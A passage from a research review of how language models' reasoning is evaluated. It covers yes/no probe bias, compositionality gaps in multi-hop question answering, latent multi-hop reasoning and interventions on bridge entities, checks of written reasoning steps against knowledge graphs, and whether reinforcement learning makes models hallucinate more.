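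The speed of the improvement fits this explanation. The set of 300 real examples contained 50 orderings, but it raised the full-task score by 13.7 points, more than half of the eventual gain. A model can't learn much about everyday life from 50 plans, but it can learn that the list should include every step and end with the goal.

The conventions make much less sense in a probe. For example, asking whether to close the fridge before "Get glass of milk" is confusing because the milk is already in the glass by then.

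Low scores also suggest that format matters. After SFT on graphs, Qwen scored 48.8% on the full task, slightly lower than a random sequence would, while its probe score rose by 5.2 points. Two Llama models scored only 25.8% and 33.6% after graph reinforcement learning. Unless they systematically ordered steps backwards, they must often have left steps out or failed to give a usable list.

The real examples included no yes/no questions about order, although about a third asked for a yes/no or true/false answer on other subjects. Training can change what a model writes without changing its yes/no judgments to match. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then trained them on sentences giving a different cure. The models named the new cure when asked for one, but accepted both cures when asked to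 check each.

In the same experiments, however, models learned to recognise new facts before they could produce them, so yes/no questions are not generally harder, and the gap on ProScript is the less usual kind. Practice at ordering could explain the gap, since it prepares the model directly for the full task. Some of the benefit seems to have carried over to the probes, where the score rose from 57.5% to 68.1%. That rise would be hard to explain if the improvement in ordering were only hallucination, though the model may also have become less biased in its yes/no replies.

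### Seeing the other steps

The full task also includes the other steps in the plan, which can clarify the order. For example, they can show whether a traveller needs a visa before boarding a plane or can get one on arrival. The printed ProScript probe refers to "certain steps" the person has already completed but doesn't list them.

To measure how much context helps, Sakaguchi and colleagues trained one version of the T5 model to judge pairs of events separately and another to read the goal and all the events before writing the whole plan. The first scored 67.6 and the second 75.7 on F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong links. Each version was trained on its own format, so the 8-point advantage probably comes largely from context. If context helped Qwen by a similar amount, it would account for about half of Qwen's 17-point gap.

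Ordering all the events at once helps less reliably when the pairwise method also has the full context. In *Beyond Pairwise*, Eirew, Bar and Dagan (2025) had GPT-4o order events in news stories, either one pair at a time or all together, with the full text each time. On their own set of stories, the pairwise answers averaged 29 contradictions per story, such as A before B, B before C, and C before A. Ordering all the events together reduced this to 10, but the F1 score fell from 67.2 to 62.3. The score rose to 68.5 when the model first wrote a timeline in ordinary prose. The best method scored 74.5 by combining five such attempts and using a separate program to remove every contradiction. A ProScript sequence can't contain contradictions of this kind, but these results suggest that consistency alone wouldn't give Qwen a 17-point advantage.

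### Models that prefer "yes" or "no"

The probe scores could also be low because the model is biased towards one answer. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for half of the probes and "no" for the other half. A model that accepts 90% of the correct orders but rejects only 25% of the wrong ones would score 57.5%, the same as untuned Qwen. This score might greatly understate the model's ability to order events.

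Zhang and colleagues never state how many probes should get each reply. The correct reply is "yes" in one of their examples and "no" in another. If the replies were balanced, a strong preference either way would pull the score towards 50%. If most of the correct replies were "yes", a preference for "yes" would raise the score instead. The wording may also encourage "yes", since doing step 1 before step 2 sounds right whatever the steps are. The full-task prompt warns that the numbers don't indicate the order, but the printed probe has no such warning. (The paper does say that it shortened some of the prompts it prints.)

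*CaT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), a similar test with balanced questions, found a strong preference for "yes". It showed models a whole recipe and asked whether one step must happen before or after another. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, where the two steps could go in either order. Llama3-8B was right on 84% of the "yes" questions and 23% of the "no" questions, and GPT-4o on 92% and 19%. GPT-4o also changed its answer in about a fifth of cases when "must A happen before B?" became "must B happen after A?" These models could see every step, so adding context to the ProScript probes might not be enough to fix them.

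Newer models still have such preferences, but not always for "yes". Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes/no questions about what follows from statements such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party". They mostly had the models answer without written reasoning. Within the Qwen3 family, the models with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters favoured "yes", while those with 4, 14 and 32 billion favoured "no". Braun found that models mostly lean towards "no" in English. So we can't assume which way Qwen2.5-7B leans on the ProScript probes.

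Such a preference can distort the verdict much more than the reasoning. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) gave models the same school arithmetic problems in several formats and graded the reasoning by hand. When the question proposed an answer and asked "True or False", Gemma 7B was right 98% of the time if the answer was "true" and 10% if it was "false". Its reasoning was fully correct in 57% of the "true" cases and 46% of the "false" ones. GPT-4o leaned the other way on short story puzzles, with 68% accuracy when the answer was "true" and 97% when it was "false".

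Small changes in wording can affect a model's accuracy even when the question isn't yes/no. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 correctly answered 26.3% of a set of questions about facts tied to dates. When a phrase such as "5 years ago" replaced the year, it correctly answered only half of the questions it had gotten right before.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

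The easiest check needs no new model runs. Zhang's team could rescore the saved answers without the two added steps and count how many sequences were incomplete. If most of the gain disappeared, it would have come from learning the conventions.

They could also repeat each probe with the full list of steps in the prompt. A rise in the probe scores would show how much the missing context had mattered. To control for a preference for "yes" or "no", they could ask about both orders of every pair and give credit only if the model accepts the right one and rejects the wrong one. A model that always answers "yes" would then score zero, and one that guesses at random would score 25%.

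A finer version would use the model's confidence. *RankAlign* (2025) compares how strongly a model favours producing an answer with how strongly it favours "yes" when asked whether that answer is correct. On ProScript, researchers could check whether the model gives "yes" a higher probability for the right order than for the reverse, even if it replies "yes" to both.

Testing whether unequal practice explains the gap requires new training. One copy of the model could train on full orderings, a second on yes/no questions about the same plans, and a third on both. If the first two each improved only in the format they had practised, and the third did well in both, the original gap would mostly reflect unequal practice. If the third copy wrote good orderings but still failed the yes/no questions, unequal practice would be a poor explanation.

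None of these tests would show whether the model works out the constraints or just repeats the usual routine. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) points out that a model's tendency to produce an answer reflects how common the answer is as well as whether it is correct. In everyday plans, the common order is usually correct, so a model can score well just by repeating it. Unusual goals would make the common order differ from the correct one. For example, if the milk is already on the table and the fridge holds only the glass, the correct plan is to open the fridge for the glass and leave the milk where it is until it is time to pour.

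## Answering a multi-hop question without knowing its parts

The probes in the last two sections come from older tests that use "multi-hop" questions, whose answers depend on several facts in a row, each called a hop. The airport question has two hops, linked by Stockholm, its "bridge entity." Since 2020, several teams have asked models about each hop separately, and all have found models that answer the full question correctly but fail some of its hops. The early results come from models much weaker than today's, but they exposed shortcuts that still complicate these tests.

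### Right answers with failed sub-questions

In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a collection based on Wikipedia. A program split each question into two simpler ones, and people corrected the results. Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the necessary facts. One question asks when Guns N' Roses did a promotion for the film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. The film is *End of Days* and the year is 1999. One system answered the full question correctly but named *True Lies* when asked only for the film.

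The three systems tested wrote no reasoning. The "model failure rate" is the share of correct answers for which a system got at least one sub-question wrong (U divided by accuracy). It ranged from 49.8% to 60.4% under strict scoring, which marked "1986 to 2013" wrong because the reference answer was "from 1986 to 2013". Counting near matches as correct lowers the range to 38–49%.

These probes predicted the answers much better than the Knowledge Crosswords probes did. Counting near matches, the systems got 90% to 92% of the full questions right when they passed both probes, and 48% to 61% when they failed at least one. Tang and colleagues suggest that when the systems succeeded despite failing a probe, they were matching words. The paragraph about the song mentions Guns N' Roses close to "1999", so a system could find the year without identifying the film.

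*Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2022) found the same thing in two models that write their own answers. UnifiedQA answered from memory, while RAG received passages containing the answers. If a model needed both hops, its score on full questions couldn't be higher than its score on the harder hop, but both models scored slightly higher on full questions than on first hops. UnifiedQA correctly answered 32.9% of the first hops, 49.1% of the second hops and 33.3% of the full questions. RAG's scores were 58.7%, 65.1% and 60.3%.

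Success on the full question depended most on the last hop. UnifiedQA answered 85% of the full questions correctly when it got both hops right and 46% when it got only the last one right. For RAG, the figures were 88% and 75%.

One example asks for the stadium of the team that won the 2006 NFC championship in American football. The model correctly answered CenturyLink Field, where the Seattle Seahawks played. But when asked which team had won the championship, it named the Indianapolis Colts. If it had used this wrong answer to find the stadium, it should have named the Colts' stadium. The model therefore almost certainly did not use the Colts to reach CenturyLink Field, and its only false statement was its answer to the question about the winning team.

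The same argument applies whenever different bridge entities lead to different answers. A false bridge entity then normally produces a wrong answer, so a right answer is evidence that the model didn't use it. The Uppsala mistake in the airport question is an exception because Stockholm and Uppsala share an airport.

### How a model can skip the first hop

A model can sometimes find the answer from its type alone. If a question asks for a stadium and only one appears in the passages, the model can answer correctly without identifying the team that plays there. The last hop alone can also nearly determine the answer, for example when the passages mention only one film that Guns N' Roses promoted.

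Popularity is another shortcut. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without using her year of birth, either because that is a common answer to questions about countries or because its training text often mentioned Johansson and the United States together.

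A partial answer to the first hop can also be enough to answer the full question. In a question about French leaders used by Jiang and colleagues, the first hop had two correct answers, Nicolas Sarkozy and François Hollande. The model gave only Sarkozy and so failed the probe for that hop, but Sarkozy was the answer to the full question.

### Right parts, wrong whole

A model can also get a multi-hop question wrong when it has the facts needed to answer it. One question in the same study asks who was president in 2011 of the country where Corona Light is made. The model had the facts that the beer comes from Mexico and that Felipe Calderón was Mexico's president, but it answered Juan Manuel Santos, who was president of Colombia.

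Press and colleagues (2023) named this kind of failure the compositionality gap. Published figures for it are hard to compare because they use different denominators. In Tang and colleagues' results, with near matches counted, the gap was 4.0% to 4.5% of all questions, or 8% to 10% of the questions whose parts the system got right.

Training on multi-hop questions can close much of the gap without making a model better at the single hops. Jiang and colleagues trained two copies of each model, one only on single-hop questions and the other on both single-hop and multi-hop questions. Both copies of UnifiedQA got about 33% of the first hops and 49% of the second hops right, but adding multi-hop training raised accuracy on the full questions from 17.0% to 33.3%. For RAG, it raised accuracy on the full questions from 34.0% to 60.3%, although accuracy on the single hops fell slightly.

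Accuracy on full questions can therefore double while accuracy on the steps stays the same, without any increase in hallucination. Some of the gain may have come from learning shortcuts. But much of it probably came from learning to handle two-part questions, because extra training only on pairs of single-hop questions, written one after the other, also raised UnifiedQA to 25.7% and RAG to 53.9%.

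### Changing the facts to rule out recall

A model may answer a question about real people and places from memory, even if the prompt supplies passages to answer from. *CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore used a language model to replace names and other key details in Wikipedia passages, then translated the text into Chinese and back to change the wording. People checked the passages and the new questions about them. A model that answers from memory should get these questions wrong.

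GPT-4 answered 69.9% of a sample of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 53.1% of the two-hop questions about altered passages, but the two sets differ in more than their facts. Wu and colleagues made a closer comparison by altering passages from HotpotQA itself. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 65.6% when the names changed, and to 63.5% after the rewording. OpenAI's o1-preview fell from 78.4% to 68.2% overall. Recall may explain 8 to 10 points of the original scores, or less if the altered passages were also harder to read.

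They also asked the sub-questions separately. The table below splits the correct answers to 300 altered two-hop questions into supported (S) and unsupported (U).

| Model | S | U | Accuracy | Accuracy if both parts pass | Accuracy if at least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.3% | 17.7% | 31.0% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4 | 36.3% | 8.0% | 44.3% | 75% | 16% |
| o1-preview | 45.2% | 8.9% | 54.1% | 82% | 20% |

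Wu and colleagues conclude that models' scores are inflated because many correct answers come from incorrect reasoning chains. Unsupported answers made up 57% of GPT-3.5's correct answers, compared with 18% of GPT-4's and 16% of o1-preview's, so the conclusion fits GPT-3.5 much better than the other two. From GPT-3.5 to o1-preview, accuracy rose by 23 points, as S rose by 32 and U fell by 9. The reverse happened when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen and tested it on StrategyQA.

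The last hop still mattered most. GPT-4 answered 61% of the full questions correctly when it passed only the last probe, and 7% when it passed only the first. The 61% is based on fewer than 30 questions. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because the last sub-question has the same answer as the full question.

### Questions with four hops

Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, tested newer models on longer questions. Their test set has 967 questions, each with four hops and four answer options, and at least one hop requires some mathematics. One question concerns political parties in the home country of the author of *Candida*. It asks which of them dates from a certain number of years before 1968, and that number is how many different three-person committees a group of seven can form. The hops are:

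1. Bernard Shaw wrote *Candida*.
2. Shaw was a citizen of Ireland.
3. Seven people can form 35 different committees of three.
4. The Irish party that dates from 1933, 35 years before 1968, is Fine Gael.

According to the paper, this structure prevents models from skipping the intermediate steps. But all four options in this example are parties in Ireland, so a model can skip the first two hops and just look for the party that dates from 1933.

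The single-hop probes were also multiple choice, and each one supplied the correct answers to the hops before it. Gu and colleagues grouped the full questions by how many probes a model had failed. Even when the models had passed all four probes, they answered only about 60% of the full questions correctly without writing out any steps. Writing out the steps raised this by 21.9 points. The benefit shrank with each additional failed probe and disappeared at three. Writing out the steps seems to help a model combine the facts it has, but it can't supply missing ones.

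The 60% suggests a compositionality gap of about 40% for direct answers, but part of that gap comes from lucky guesses on the probes. GPT-5.4 got 66% of the last hops right when answering directly. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, about a sixth of those correct answers were luck.

Gu and colleagues achieved a large gain by training Qwen3-8B on 10,296 machine-generated questions of the same kind, using SFT and then GRPO. They also tested the model without answer options, counting a reply as correct only if it exactly matched the reference.

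| Qwen3-8B | With four options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Original, answering directly | 25.7% | 9.3% |
| Fine-tuned, answering directly | 53.8% | 11.8% |
| Original, writing out its steps | 56.4% | 21.8% |

The original model did slightly better than the fine-tuned one when it wrote out its steps, so it already had much of the necessary knowledge. On questions without answer options, fine-tuning added only 2.5 points, although half of the SFT examples had no options either. A more lenient score based on word overlap also rose only slightly, from 13.8 to 18.0. Most of the 28-point gain therefore seems to depend on having options to choose from, which probably also explains much of the gain on Knowledge Crosswords.

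Gu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly taught the model to combine facts rather than teaching it new ones. Their evidence is entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. When the prompt supplied the correct answers to the earlier hops, the original model became less certain from one hop to the next, while the fine-tuned model became more certain. But entropy measures confidence, and a model can become more confident in wrong answers. The paper doesn't report how often the fine-tuned model got the single hops right, so we can't divide its gain into S and U.

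### Using a document without passing the question about it

A model can fail a test question about a document that still helps it answer the full question. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of documents, often in different languages. In one example, an English document identifies Shirley Temple as the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*, and a French document gives the government position she later held. They discarded any question that the models could answer with one of the documents missing, which removes most cases where a model recalls the answer and many last-hop shortcuts.

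When everything was in English, Gemma failed the first sub-question but passed the second for 7% of the full questions it got right. This rose to 33% when the question was in Chinese and at least one document was in another language. Gemma also passed both sub-questions for up to 18% of the full questions it got wrong, and the rate was highest when everything was in Chinese.

Meng and colleagues tested whether Gemma was using the first document by removing pieces of the text and measuring how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The first document accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect. Its share was usually larger when the model had failed the first sub-question than when it had passed both. Adding documents on similar topics also lowered the scores on these questions more than adding unrelated ones did.

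The model evidently needed something from the document, but this doesn't prove that it identified Temple. It may have used the information without being able to give it as an answer, or it may have known the answer but written it in a form that the scoring rejected. On full questions in Arabic, Chinese and Russian, Gemma replied in the wrong language more often when the documents were in other languages. If it did the same on the sub-questions, some of the 33% are language errors.

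### Combining facts without writing them down

When a model answers immediately, it writes no steps to check, but it may still carry out the hops internally. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, so an early layer could identify the bridge entity and later layers could use it to find the answer. This process is hard to distinguish from recall or guessing.

One way to test this is to teach the model invented facts, which it can't have seen together before. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models recalled the individual facts perfectly but did no better than chance at combining them without written steps. Small models can learn to do this when trained from scratch, as Yao, Du and colleagues showed in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They found that the training data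 needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, while the number of layers needed grew linearly.

Models seem to combine facts better if they learned them in their original training. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested this with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The design limits the usual shortcuts in several ways:

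- Each type of question has many possible answers, so always giving the most common one scores below 5%.
- The linked facts have little to do with each other, so they are unlikely to appear together in training text.
- The questions avoid familiar phrases such as "17th US president", which a model may treat as just another name for Andrew Johnson.

Under these conditions, GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 reached 31% and 7%, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 60% and 34%. All the models were at or near chance on four hops. For Opus 4 and Gemini, the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler has no useful content but gives the model more positions at which to compute. Without it, Gemini scored 46% on two hops and 18% on three.

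Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and rejected any response that included reasoning. Some of the remaining responses may still have involved hidden reasoning, but Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows a large compositionality gap when it can't reason in writing. It got 99.7% of the single hops right, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Without writing, it did worse than Opus 4, failing more than two thirds of the two-hop questions. When the prompt contained tables of the possible facts for each hop, and repeated both the tables and the question, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly. The difficulty seems to lie more in recalling one fact after another than in following the links between them.

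Newer models can handle longer chains. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) estimates that GPT-6 Astra can manage about four or five hops without written steps, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was informal, with 24 prompts each run at least 20 times per model. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning text in any of the runs.

Four of the prompts have the same answer and the same final hops. The shortest starts from Belgrade. The model must identify the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The other three prompts describe Belgrade less and less directly.

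| Starting point | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same capital, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, as it should if the model has to work through the earlier hops. A model that guessed from the end of the question should do about equally well on all four. Subramani suggests that Astra may owe its ability to its looped design, which passes information through the same layers more than once, giving it several chances to recall a fact. This is only a hypothesis, since the test didn't examine the model's internals.

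### Finding the middle entity and changing it

Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the bridge entity directly. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether mentioning the song made the model internally recall Stevie Wonder, and whether it then used what it knew about Wonder's mother. A model could recall Wonder and still reach the answer some other way, so a stronger test is to replace the entity inside the model and see whether the answer changes to match.

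Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, changed internal representations in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B as the models answered multi-hop questions. In a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, they replaced the representation of France, the bridge entity, with that of China and checked whether the answer became the renminbi. Replacing the bridge entity changed the answer as predicted in 85% of cases for Llama and 97% for Qwen. Replacing the relation, for example "currency" with "capital", worked in only about 56% of cases for Llama and 55% for Qwen. At least for the bridge entity, this is good evidence that the models' answers can depend on a step they never wrote.

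The same study helps explain the compositionality gap. When Llama answered both parts and the full question correctly, the researchers could detect the bridge entity at the end of the question in 68% of cases (53% for Qwen). When the model knew both facts but couldn't combine the second with any other route to the same bridge entity, they detected it in only 18% of cases for Llama and 19% for Qwen. In Llama, it also tended to appear in much later layers, leaving fewer layers to compute the second hop. Copying the representation from the middle of the question to the end fixed many of these failures, because the models had retrieved the first fact but hadn't carried it to the end of the question.

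Some correct answers come without any detectable intermediate steps. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, gave Qwen2.5-72B arithmetic problems such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5 and A = B − 1, and asked for A without written steps. The model got 65.2% of these five-step problems right. Yu trained simple classifiers to read each value from the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt. The classifiers recovered the first and last values but hardly any in between. Yu suspects that the model was guessing from experience.

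At least two other explanations are possible. The model could add up all the changes at once (8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1 = 9), which is valid arithmetic and requires none of the intermediate values. Or it could work out each value as it reads that line and store it there, where classifiers trained on the end of the prompt wouldn't find it. The second explanation fits another of Yu's results. When the equations appeared in reverse order, so that the model couldn't work out any value until the last line, accuracy fell to 14.9%.

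Yu also tested a smaller Mistral model that other researchers had trained to do its steps internally. On three-step problems, the classifiers found the values appearing one after another in successive layers, and the model got 78.2% right. On five-step problems, it ran out of layers before the last steps and got 4.8% right. This model had the clearest internal steps but was much less accurate than the one whose steps were hard to find.

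### What a failed step can mean

Models can combine facts internally, so a missing written step is weak evidence that the model skipped it. This applies to the fine-tuned Qwen in the graph-training study, since Qwen2.5-7B is one of the two models whose answers Yao and colleagues changed by swapping the bridge entity.

A failed probe is stronger evidence, but what it shows depends on the question. In the stadium question, the wrong team should have led to the wrong stadium, so the correct answer suggests that the model didn't use its wrong reply about the team. On a yes/no question, a false step can still lead to the right answer. For example, a model that is wrong about which battery a Toyota Prius uses could still correctly answer whether a microwave can melt it. Some of the unsupported answers on StrategyQA could therefore rest on false steps that the model actually used, though nobody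 has shown this.

To help separate these cases, researchers could take full questions that Qwen answers correctly despite failing a probe, and look for the bridge entity inside the model as it answers. If they find the correct entity and swapping it changes the answer, the model knew and used the fact despite failing the probe. If they find a wrong entity and replacing it changes the answer, the model relied on a false step, equivalent to a hallucinated step but not written out. If they find nothing, a shortcut becomes only somewhat more likely, because the same method missed the bridge entity in a third to a half of the cases where the model got both the parts and the whole right.

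## Checking the facts that a model writes down

When a model writes out its steps, researchers can check them against known facts without separate probes. Models sometimes reach correct answers after making false statements, but many of the steps that fail these checks are true or merely incomplete. The evidence that reinforcement learning makes the steps less factual is weaker than some papers suggest.

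### From sentences to a path

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each made of two entities and the relation between them, such as (Greece, languages spoken, Greek). Freebase, a public knowledge graph, holds about 126 million triples. *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2024) used Freebase to check reasoning traces from six models that are now several generations old.

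The models first saw five worked examples with numbered steps. For the question "People from the country that contains Corfu speak what language?", one model wrote that Corfu is in Greece and that the main language there is Greek. A program then checked each trace as follows:

1. It turned every written step and every triple into a list of numbers representing its meaning.
2. For each step, it found the ten triples with the most similar numbers.
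3. It rescored those triples by averaging three values between 0 and 1: the similarity in meaning, and how closely each of the triple's two entities matched the words of the step. The triple with the highest average became the step's match.
4. If the best score for any step was below 0.7, the trace had a factual error.
5. Otherwise, each triple had to begin with the entity that ended the previous one, as in Corfu → Greece → Greek.
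6. The final answer had to be correct.

A trace passes only if the answer is also right, so the share of passing traces is a version of S. The table gives the results for 1,421 questions from ComplexWebQuestions, nearly all two-hop, as percentages of all questions.

| Model | Accuracy | S (trace passes) | U (trace fails) | Unsupported share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35.7 | 24.6 | 11.0 | 31% |
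| Qwen 7B | 28.4 | 16.9 | 11.5 | 40% |
| Qwen 14B | 36.4 | 24.7 | 11.7 | 32% |
| Vicuna 33B | 42.3 | 15.1 | 27.2 | 64% |
| LLaMA2 70B | 49.3 | 33.6 | 15.7 | 32% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 48.2 | 35.9 | 12.3 | 26% |

Nguyen and colleagues measured the gap with F1 scores, which are also affected by how often a model declined to answer or ignored the format, and found that it averaged about 16 points. They concluded that the gap grows with model size, but ChatGPT, which they took to be the largest model, had the smallest unsupported share. On their second set, GrailQA, between 82% and 95% of the correct answers had a failing trace. The gap tended to grow with model size there, but when nearly every trace fails, the gap mostly tracks accuracy.

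They also gave the models ready-made paths, some valid and some corrupted, and concluded from the high scores that models can recognize valid reasoning. But LLaMA2 got its score of 78% mostly by answering "no". It rejected at least 96% of each kind of corrupted path, but accepted only 19% of the valid ones.

### When a true step fails

One question asks about the currency of the country where the Brazilian cruzado was used. A model wrote that the cruzado was Brazil's currency from 1986 to 1989 and that Brazil was the country that used it, then correctly answered "Brazilian real". Both steps are true, so neither was hallucinated, but the trace failed because it left out the fact that Brazil now uses the real.

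The matching can also fail when a true statement is less specific than the graph. When asked where the author of *The Story of My Life* died, a model wrote that Helen Keller died in Connecticut. The graph lists the town, Easton, and the match scored only 0.57, so the check counted the statement as a factual error.

False statements can also pass the check. Suppose the graph gives a politician's year of birth as 1943 and the model writes 1934. The name matches exactly and scores 1, and the years share enough digits to score about 0.75. Even if the similarity in meaning scored only 0.4, the average would be 0.72, and the false date would pass.

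To see how common such errors were, two doctoral students marked 100 of ChatGPT's traces. The program accepted only 84% of the traces that the students considered sound, while 95% of those it accepted were sound. If these rates hold for the whole set, ChatGPT's true S was about 41% and its true U was about 7%, a little over half the measured U. The students compared the traces with the benchmark's own paths, so they would also have rejected a valid trace that took a different path, such as one that answered the Corfu question from the fact that people on Corfu speak Greek, without mentioning Greece.

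Knowledge graphs also leave out many true facts. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that the graph was complete, but to save space they searched only the parts of Freebase that the benchmarks' own database queries returned. Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysis of LLM's "Spurious" Correct Answers* that even the full Wikidata, a knowledge graph linked to Wikipedia, contained all the facts needed for only 31% of their HotpotQA questions and 29% of their Japanese ones. A program that rejected every fact missing from Wikidata would mark most of the correct derivations on these sets as wrong.

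### Wrong dates, right order

Ishii and colleagues avoided most of these problems by checking the facts by hand. They had GPT-4, now also an old model, write the triples behind each answer, and they accepted any that were correct and sufficient, even if they differed from the benchmark's own. The questions came from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA (a similar English set) and JEMHopQA (a Japanese one). They also tested small sets of only questions that compare numbers or dates.

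| Questions | S | U | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (100) | 50.0% | 8.0% | 58.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (100) | 39.0% | 18.0% | 57.0% |
| JEMHopQA (120) | 47.5% | 15.8% | 63.3% |
| Number and date comparisons from 2WikiMultiHopQA (30) | 40.0% | 46.7% | 86.7% |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, 18 of the 57 correct answers had a failed derivation. This is the source of the paper's headline claim that up to 31% of correct answers are "spurious". On the benchmark's comparison questions, more than half of the correct answers had a failed derivation.

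One comparison question was whether Ivan Foster or Ian Paisley was born first. GPT-4 correctly answered Paisley, but gave Foster's year of birth as 1934 instead of 1943. This is a hallucinated step, but unlike the wrong football team in the stadium question, it could have led to the correct answer, because Paisley was born in 1926, before either date.

Another question was where Ernest Gottlieb's father was born. GPT-4 named the father as Leopold instead of Augustus, but correctly gave the birthplace as Dessau. The false step is less likely to have produced the answer here, unless the model had also linked the name Leopold with Dessau. Such cases were rare, and more than 90% of the spurious answers came from questions that involve a comparison.

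Across the four sets of number and date comparisons, GPT-4 answered correctly in 41 of the 56 cases (73%) where a derivation failed. If it had made up numbers at random, it should have gotten about half right, since these questions normally offer two choices. Many of its wrong numbers must therefore have been close enough to preserve the order. These hallucinated steps often contained some real information, but a user who relied on the dates would still have been misled.

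Ishii and colleagues assume that the triples GPT-4 wrote are the facts it used. A later section describes tests of whether an answer depends on the written steps.

### Does reinforcement learning make models less factual?

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, a paper also known as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, argued that it does. They compared six pairs of models, where one model in each pair had extra training to write long traces. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, HalluQA tests for hallucinations in Chinese, and HaluEval asks which of two candidate answers is correct. DeepSeek-R1, trained with reinforcement learning, did worse than DeepSeek-V3 on all three:

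| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.0% | 70.6% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% | 51.8% | 51.1% |

The other results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. In four of the six pairs, the reasoning model was a "distilled" one, which had learned by SFT to imitate R1's traces. The distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 11.6% on HaluEval, where random guessing would score about 50%. Lack of knowledge can't explain a score that low, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer or systematically tended to choose the wrong one. Outside the six pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 beat GPT-4o on all three tests.

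To find the cause, Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval cases that V3 had gotten right and R1 had gotten wrong. Most often, an intermediate step was wrong. The next most common fault was a final answer that didn't match R1's sound reasoning. In other cases, R1 found what it needed for the right answer but kept reasoning until it reached a wrong one. Because all 200 cases ended in a wrong answer, they can't be used to estimate how often a false step comes before a right one. Li and Ng also didn't examine the questions that R1 got right and V3 got wrong.

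Their theoretical argument concerns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the chance of a correct answer is p, a single attempt gives a training signal g with probability p and nothing otherwise. The average signal is pg, and its variance is p(1 − p)|g|². Li and Ng call this variance extremely high when p is small, but p(1 − p) is then close to zero. What does become large is the noise relative to the signal:

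variance / (average signal)² = (1 − p) / p

The ratio is 1 when the model is right half the time and 99 when it is right once in a hundred attempts. Li and Ng add that the model must keep trying varied answers to find one that earns a reward, and that this increases the risk of fabrication. A model that always gives the same wrong answer also never gets a signal to change. That may explain why old errors persist, but it doesn't explain why training would create new ones.

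None of this explains why false steps accompany correct answers. Their simpler hypothesis explains it by proposing that an outcome reward also reinforces false steps that happen to precede a right answer.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, reached a different conclusion about R1. They tested released models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions that the models had to answer from memory, and grouped the models by how their developers had trained them to reason. The table shows the range of changes in accuracy compared with a version of the model without this training.

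| Reasoning training | Pairs | SimpleQA (points) | TriviaQA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| SFT only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

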